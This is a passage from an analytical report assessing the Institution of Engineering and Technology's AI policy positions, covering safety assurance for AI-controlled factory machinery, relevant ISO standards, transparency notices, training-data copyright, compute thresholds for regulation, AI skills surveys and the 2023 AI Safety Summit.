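It may therefore be better to count approaches than hours. The camera can miss at most one person in a million if someone approaches once an hour, but one in a thousand if someone approaches once every thousand hours. In the second case, about 3,000 successful trials would be enough, and a factory could stage those in a few weeks. The trials would be hard to make realistic, because volunteers who know about the camera tend to walk upright into its view, while a real worker may be crouching behind a trolley.

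The calculation no longer holds if conditions change. Suppose all the testing took place in good light, and the factory then adds an evening shift that makes up a tenth of its hours. In dim light the camera misses someone once every 10,000 hours. Even if it never fails in daylight, the overall rate is one failure per 100,000 hours, ten times the target. Nobody could have predicted this from 342 years of daytime data. The factory could retrain the model on evening images, but it would then have a new model and have to start counting again.

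To get around this problem, the IET says engineers will in many cases need a protective layer, a fixed, rule-based system that keeps the AI within safe limits. Here, a laser scanner wired to the machine's power supply could cut the power whenever anything comes within two metres. The scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, and engineers already know how to certify it.

Suppose the scanner fails to act one time in a thousand. The two systems together then meet the target if the AI misses someone less than once every thousand hours. The factory could show that with 3,000 failure-free hours, which would take one machine about four months instead of 342 years. The safety argument now depends mostly on the scanner, which has a short specification and well-known ways of failing.

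This only works if the two systems fail independently. Sawdust could cover both the camera and the scanner, or one faulty power supply could disable both. The factory must also show that the AI cannot switch off or override the scanner. And if the AI model is poor, the scanner would be needed more often and so have more chances to fail.

The layer also loses the factory some of the output it hoped to gain from a smarter camera, because the scanner will stop the machine for a passing pallet as well as for a person. Adelard describes this as a trade-off between a safe system and an effective one, since a machine that is always stopped is perfectly safe but produces nothing.

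A simple rule can't make some uses safe. A car on a public road, for example, can't brake whenever something is within two metres. Engineers might add a second AI model to detect unfamiliar conditions, but that model would also depend on training data and so would be hard to trust for the same reasons. They could instead rely on a human supervisor. The IET thinks people have a relatively good record of responding to danger, but warns that someone who watches a mostly automatic system gets little practice at taking over. Adelard adds that supervision works only if the person can spot the problem and act in time.

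### Standards in 2026

The IET found "no generally agreed body of knowledge" on what process is sufficient to assure the safety of AI, and warned that following its guide might not be enough to comply with the law.

The pillars are a good list of things to consider, but they don't define how much evidence is enough, and that matters for what the IET asked for in 2023. HSE could hardly have set that threshold in an approved code, which has consequences in court, when the profession did not know what it should be. But even then, it could reasonably have written a narrower code that required independent protection for people near AI-controlled machines and retesting after every retraining.

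International standards bodies have made some progress since. On 8 January 2024 they published ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The IET drew on it for a sensible order of preference:

1. Apply existing safety standards to every part of the system that can meet them.
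2. Where that is impossible, identify the principle behind the standard and show that another method satisfies it.
3. Where that is impossible too, keep the AI away from anything that affects safety.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which was still a draft when the IET wrote its guide, covers AI in road vehicles. It describes safety properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle's AI poses no unreasonable risk. Adelard thinks its principles are useful in other industries, though the specification does not formally apply to them.

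ISO/IEC TS 22440 would matter more to a factory, because it is meant to turn the advice in TR 5469 into requirements. The IET expected it in 2026. It now has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to its entry in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft normally needs at least one more vote before publication, so the complete set looked unlikely to be ready much before the end of the year. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1, the requirements, as a planned document in its *Artificial intelligence* entry.

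The IET's guide has had a modest influence on nuclear regulation. Adelard's March 2026 report for ONR cites the guide as background and summarises it briefly in an appendix, which notes the IET's support for assurance cases. The report builds its own framework rather than adopting the guide's ten pillars. It is a contractor's advice to ONR, not a statement of ONR policy.

Adelard's conclusions are nonetheless close to the IET's. It found that nobody can yet show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology. Nuclear operators normally have to show that the developers of a computer-based safety system followed excellent practice and that independent assessors checked the result. AI makes both harder to show, because good practice is still unsettled and assessors often have little to examine except test results. Adelard suggests that operators begin with uses that have no effect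 on safety. It wants ONR's assurance methods to cover AI with limited control, such as adjusting one valve within fixed bounds, before anyone attempts full autonomy. Its topics for further research include the limits of testing and the design of safety monitors, two of the problems the IET had raised in 2024.

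## Large models, skills and the AI Safety Summit

For large language models, the IET asked mainly for information about when organisations use them, what errors they make and what data they were trained on. Engineers can put a protective layer around a camera that stops one machine, but a large language model is harder to contain because the same model might draft an email, summarise a contract or write control software.

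### Notices and warnings

The IET wanted notices of AI use to suit the context, so that people would not ignore them as they do cookie banners. People would learn very little from a notice on every phone keyboard, satnav and spam filter. A notice would be more useful to a job applicant rejected by a program, since she might want to ask a person to review the decision.

The IET did not say how to decide which uses need a notice. One reasonable test is whether the notice could change what someone does next. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is already obvious.

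A notice is also little help after an accident. The National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of engineering bodies, pointed out in its own response to the white paper that accident investigators, lawyers and safety certification engineers need different information from ordinary users. An investigator would want to know which version of a model was running and what its sensors recorded. The IET's definition of transparency was broad enough to include this, but its practical advice was only about notices.

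In its 2024 reply, the UK government said it would require all its departments to publish details of the algorithmic tools they use, under an existing transparency standard. It made no such rule for companies and promised to keep studying which measures work.

The IET wanted guidance on the limitations of large language models to be both "comprehensive" and "visible", which is difficult. Leading developers now publish long technical documents, called system cards, about their main models, but few users read them. The short warning below a chat box that the model can make mistakes is visible but gives little detail. A reminder next to each legal citation to check that the case exists would probably help users more than either.

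Businesses have a further problem when they buy a product that another company built on a third company's model. Graham Herries, who chairs the IET's Digital Futures Policy Centre, wrote in *AI plan is welcome but has blind spots* that too much information gets lost between development and use, especially about what a system cannot do. For example, a factory might buy a maintenance assistant without learning that its developer tested it only on manuals in English.

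The IET also asked for an immediate review of AI-generated child abuse in virtual reality. The Online Safety Act 2023 has since required online platforms, including virtual ones, to tackle illegal abuse material, and in 2025 ministers introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools designed to make it.

### Training data

The IET raised two legal worries about training data, one for companies that use models and one for companies that build them.

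Users face a risk if nobody can trace who owns the data. Suppose an engineering firm asks a model to write software for a pump, and the model reproduces part of a competitor's code. The firm can infringe copyright without knowing it. A published list of training sources would help the competitor find out whether the model's developer had used its code, but the firm could not use the list to identify which lines of its new software were copies. To protect itself, the firm would need a tool that compares the output with the training data, or a promise from the supplier to cover any legal costs, which some suppliers now make. The IET did not discuss either remedy.

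Developers do not know what data they may train on, and the IET thought this was especially unclear when openly accessible data came without terms and conditions. UK copyright law is clearer on this than the IET suggested. Copyright arises automatically, so a web page with no terms is not free to copy. The exception for computer analysis of text and data covers only non-commercial research.

The position is much less clear for models trained abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. Developers therefore have a reason to train their models abroad. In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament told ministers to report on copyright and AI but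 did not change copyright law.

About a fifth of respondents to the white paper were concerned about how foundation models use data, including whether that use was lawful. The UK government referred them to a set of voluntary practices for leading AI companies.

In 2023 the IET wanted clearer law so that developers could use data with more confidence. By January 2025 its emphasis had changed, and it was calling for "firm rules on which data can and cannot be used" in training. It also wanted the government to ensure that the data was unbiased "as part of the new data centres", which is confused, because data centres house computers and have no bearing on whether the data is biased.

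### Compute as a governance tool

The white paper asked whether measuring compute could be one of the tools for governing foundation models. The IET said it would not be a good one because models were becoming more efficient, so any threshold would have to keep changing.

The premise is right. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly training methods had improved. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every *h* months, the share still needed after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Over two years, a model that originally took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train would become much cheaper to match:

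| Compute needed halves every | Share needed after two years | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4% | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 12.5% | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 30% | 3 × 10^25 |

On the middle estimate, a regulator would have to cut its threshold to an eighth of its previous level every two years to keep covering models with the same capability. Even that might not be enough, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and developers can improve models in other ways. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or have a model use more compute on each question after training.

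Whether efficiency gains make compute a poor tool depends on what the threshold is for. A fixed threshold will fail to control one known danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because somebody will soon be able to train such a model below it. But a threshold can still help a regulator find the models most likely to do something new, so that it can test them before release. Those are usually the models trained with the most compute, and efficiency gains don't change that as long as the leading companies keep spending more.

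Compute is useful as a first filter because developers must plan for it before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The UK government made this point in 2024, saying that it preferred to base rules on capability but that controls might sometimes have to be in place before a model's capability was known. Its early analysis favoured combining compute with capability tests, possibly with several thresholds.

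Half of respondents agreed with the IET that compute was an inadequate proxy, and many of them gave the same reason. But nearly half somewhat agreed that measuring it would be useful, for instance alongside other measures. The two views are compatible. The consultation had asked about measuring compute only as a tool that could be considered as part of a wider system, but the IET answered as though it would be used alone.

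Lawmakers elsewhere, though not in the UK, have used training compute to decide which models face stricter rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must test it and manage those risks. Providers can argue against this classification. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold and change the threshold itself, which largely deals with the IET's objection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue over $500 million. New York's governor signed a law with the same compute threshold in December 2025.

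When the IET answered a European consultation on general-purpose AI, it supported including these models in the Act and wanted reviews when new vulnerabilities came to light. It did not mention compute, the basis of the EU's threshold.

### Skills

The IET wanted the government to fund short AI courses, known as micro-credentials, which the Open University or other institutions with digital platforms could teach. It also wanted more funding for longer retraining, such as help with tuition fees for master's degrees in AI. As evidence, it said that half of the engineering employers who saw AI as important to growth lacked the skills to take advantage of it.

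The figure comes from a YouGov survey for the IET (2023). Between 27 September and 30 October 2022, YouGov questioned online 1,235 managers at organisations with at least six staff and at least one engineering or technology employee. It weighted the results by size and region. When asked about the next five years, 31% of the managers expected AI and machine learning to be an important area for growth in their sector, fewer than chose sustainability, data analytics or cloud computing. Of those who did, half said their organisation lacked the necessary skills and 41% said it had them.

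The IET's figure describes about 16% of engineering employers, or about 200 of those surveyed. Its base is around 400, which in a random sample would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The managers were giving opinions about their own organisations, and nobody tested their staff. The survey ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what employers now need to know about large language models.

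The survey supports public funding for training better than it supports the IET's choice of courses. Asked how the government could help most with digital skills, 40% of employers chose grants or loans for training. But only 21% rated online learning among the most effective ways to gain technical skills, against 63% for training on the job. Universities were among the best places to provide training according to 29%. Of the employers short of AI skills, 48% needed engineers with a degree or higher qualification and 32% needed technicians. A master's degree may suit some of the first group better than a short course, though a short course could suit a graduate engineer who only needs to add some AI skills.

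The IET's *UK Engineering and Technology Skills* (2025), based on a YouGov survey of 1,316 employers, gives a better argument for public money. Nearly a third said employees switch companies after upskilling or reskilling, so an employer that pays for a course may be training a competitor's staff. Half named lack of time as a barrier, which favours short courses over a master's degree. But the survey's list of digital skills didn't include AI, so the results can't show whether the gap the IET reported in 2023 has closed.

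In October 2024, the IET proposed using the Growth and Skills Levy to help small and medium-sized firms with AI training, in evidence to a House of Lords committee (*The Institution of Engineering and Technology written evidence (ACT0015)*). The levy is a reform of the charge on large employers that pays for apprenticeships. Ministers said in 2025 that it would pay for short courses in fields such as AI and engineering from April 2026, which is close to what the IET had asked for.

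### The AI Safety Summit

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced then available. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and leading developers committed to sharing their most powerful models with governments for testing.

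Stephanie Baxter, the IET's head of policy, called the Summit "an important milestone" in a comment the IET published the following week. She welcomed the declaration's attention to international cooperation and to "appropriate legal and regulatory structures". Her praise was generous, since the declaration is not binding and created no new law. On training, she again recommended micro-credentials, because employers were telling the IET that industry lacked the skills to take advantage of AI.

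Baxter did not discuss the frontier models that the Summit was about. Training can prevent some harm, for example by teaching an engineer to check a model's calculations before trusting them. It does not stop a model from giving expert help to a criminal planning a cyberattack, and in that case the user's skill increases the harm. Testing before release is meant to address such dangers, but the IET said little about it.

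The national academies engaged more directly with the Summit's priorities than Baxter, who mostly repeated what the IET had told the government in June. In a joint statement, the Royal Academy of Engineering, British Academy, Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences accepted that longer-term risks, including existential ones, were important. But they insisted that governments also deal with the effects AI was already having on people's lives and livelihoods. They wanted the public involved from the outset and backed safety standards that take account of ethics and society.

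### From the Summit to the AI plan

The IET's next general statement on AI was a two-page position paper, *The Institution of Engineering and Technology’s position statement on AI*. It is undated, but the IET most likely wrote it in the second half of 2024, after Labour had won the election. The paper refers to new data centres in "the manifesto pledges", which fits Labour's manifesto of June 2024, and several of its sentences reappear in the IET's press release of January 2025.

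In the paper, the IET repeated its calls for a statutory duty and an oversight body. It also wanted the UK to take a position between the EU and the United States, and to fund standards for evaluating whether a finished AI product is safe and effective. It widened its definition of safety to include protection from financial loss, damage to society and reputation, and harm to mental health, which would take the subject well beyond the IET's expertise in machinery.

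However, the IET misstated a result from its own survey when it said that 32% of employers had reported an AI skills gap at technician level. The figure is 32% of the employers that lacked AI skills, or about 5% of the whole sample. The IET described it more accurately in its evidence to a Lords inquiry into helping AI and creative technology firms to grow. There it asked for clear regulation and open data sets but left out the duty and the oversight body.

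On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Herries responded for the IET the same day. He called the plan ambitious and asked for better standards for assessing new AI products, more openness about training, and a bronze, silver and gold rating for the sustainability of data centres. He said regulation must be harmonised, again without mentioning the duty or the oversight body. The IET still wanted the body, as it asked for one in its undated response *Use of AI in government*.

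### Do large language models give little return?

The position paper's most questionable claim is that large language models "require a high input with little return", for which the IET gave no figures. It wanted funding moved from such "less profitable and productive" areas of AI to safety standards. The IET's web summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) policy position paper*, leaves out the claim about large language models.

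Many people had similar doubts in 2024. *Large Language Models* (2024) compared the excitement to that of the early public internet, when investors correctly saw the potential but some lost everything before anyone knew which business models would work. The comparison is useful because it separates what a technology can do from who profits from it.

The IET's judgement of what large language models can do is now badly out of date. As of late 2026, these models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

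There were signs of demand even when the IET was writing. In its November 2024 poll, reported in *ChatGPT consumes one 500ml bottle of water per 100 word request*, 39% of the public said they used ChatGPT regularly at work. In the IET's survey of engineering employers a few months later, in 2025, however, 58% used AI to optimise their products or services, but only 24% of those used large language models, or about one in seven employers overall. Far more used AI for data analysis. Managers may not have counted staff who used a chatbot for emails, but the result suggests that engineering had good uses for other kinds of AI.

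The IET could be right that training frontier models is a poor use of British funds, even though the models are very capable. British companies can pay to use American models without the government funding a British one, and public money would be small compared with what the largest developers spend. But Britain would then depend on foreign suppliers, who could raise prices or withdraw access. Computing power also has uses besides training a rival to ChatGPT. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy President responds to AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Sir John Lazar welcomed more computing power for public use and wanted it to serve small British AI firms.

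The IET's preferred alternative, safety evaluation, is a sensible specialism for Britain, and the government had already set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. But the institute's staff need a very good understanding of large language models and a lot of compute to run the tests. Some of the safety money would therefore have to be spent on large language models, the technology the IET wanted to move funding away from.
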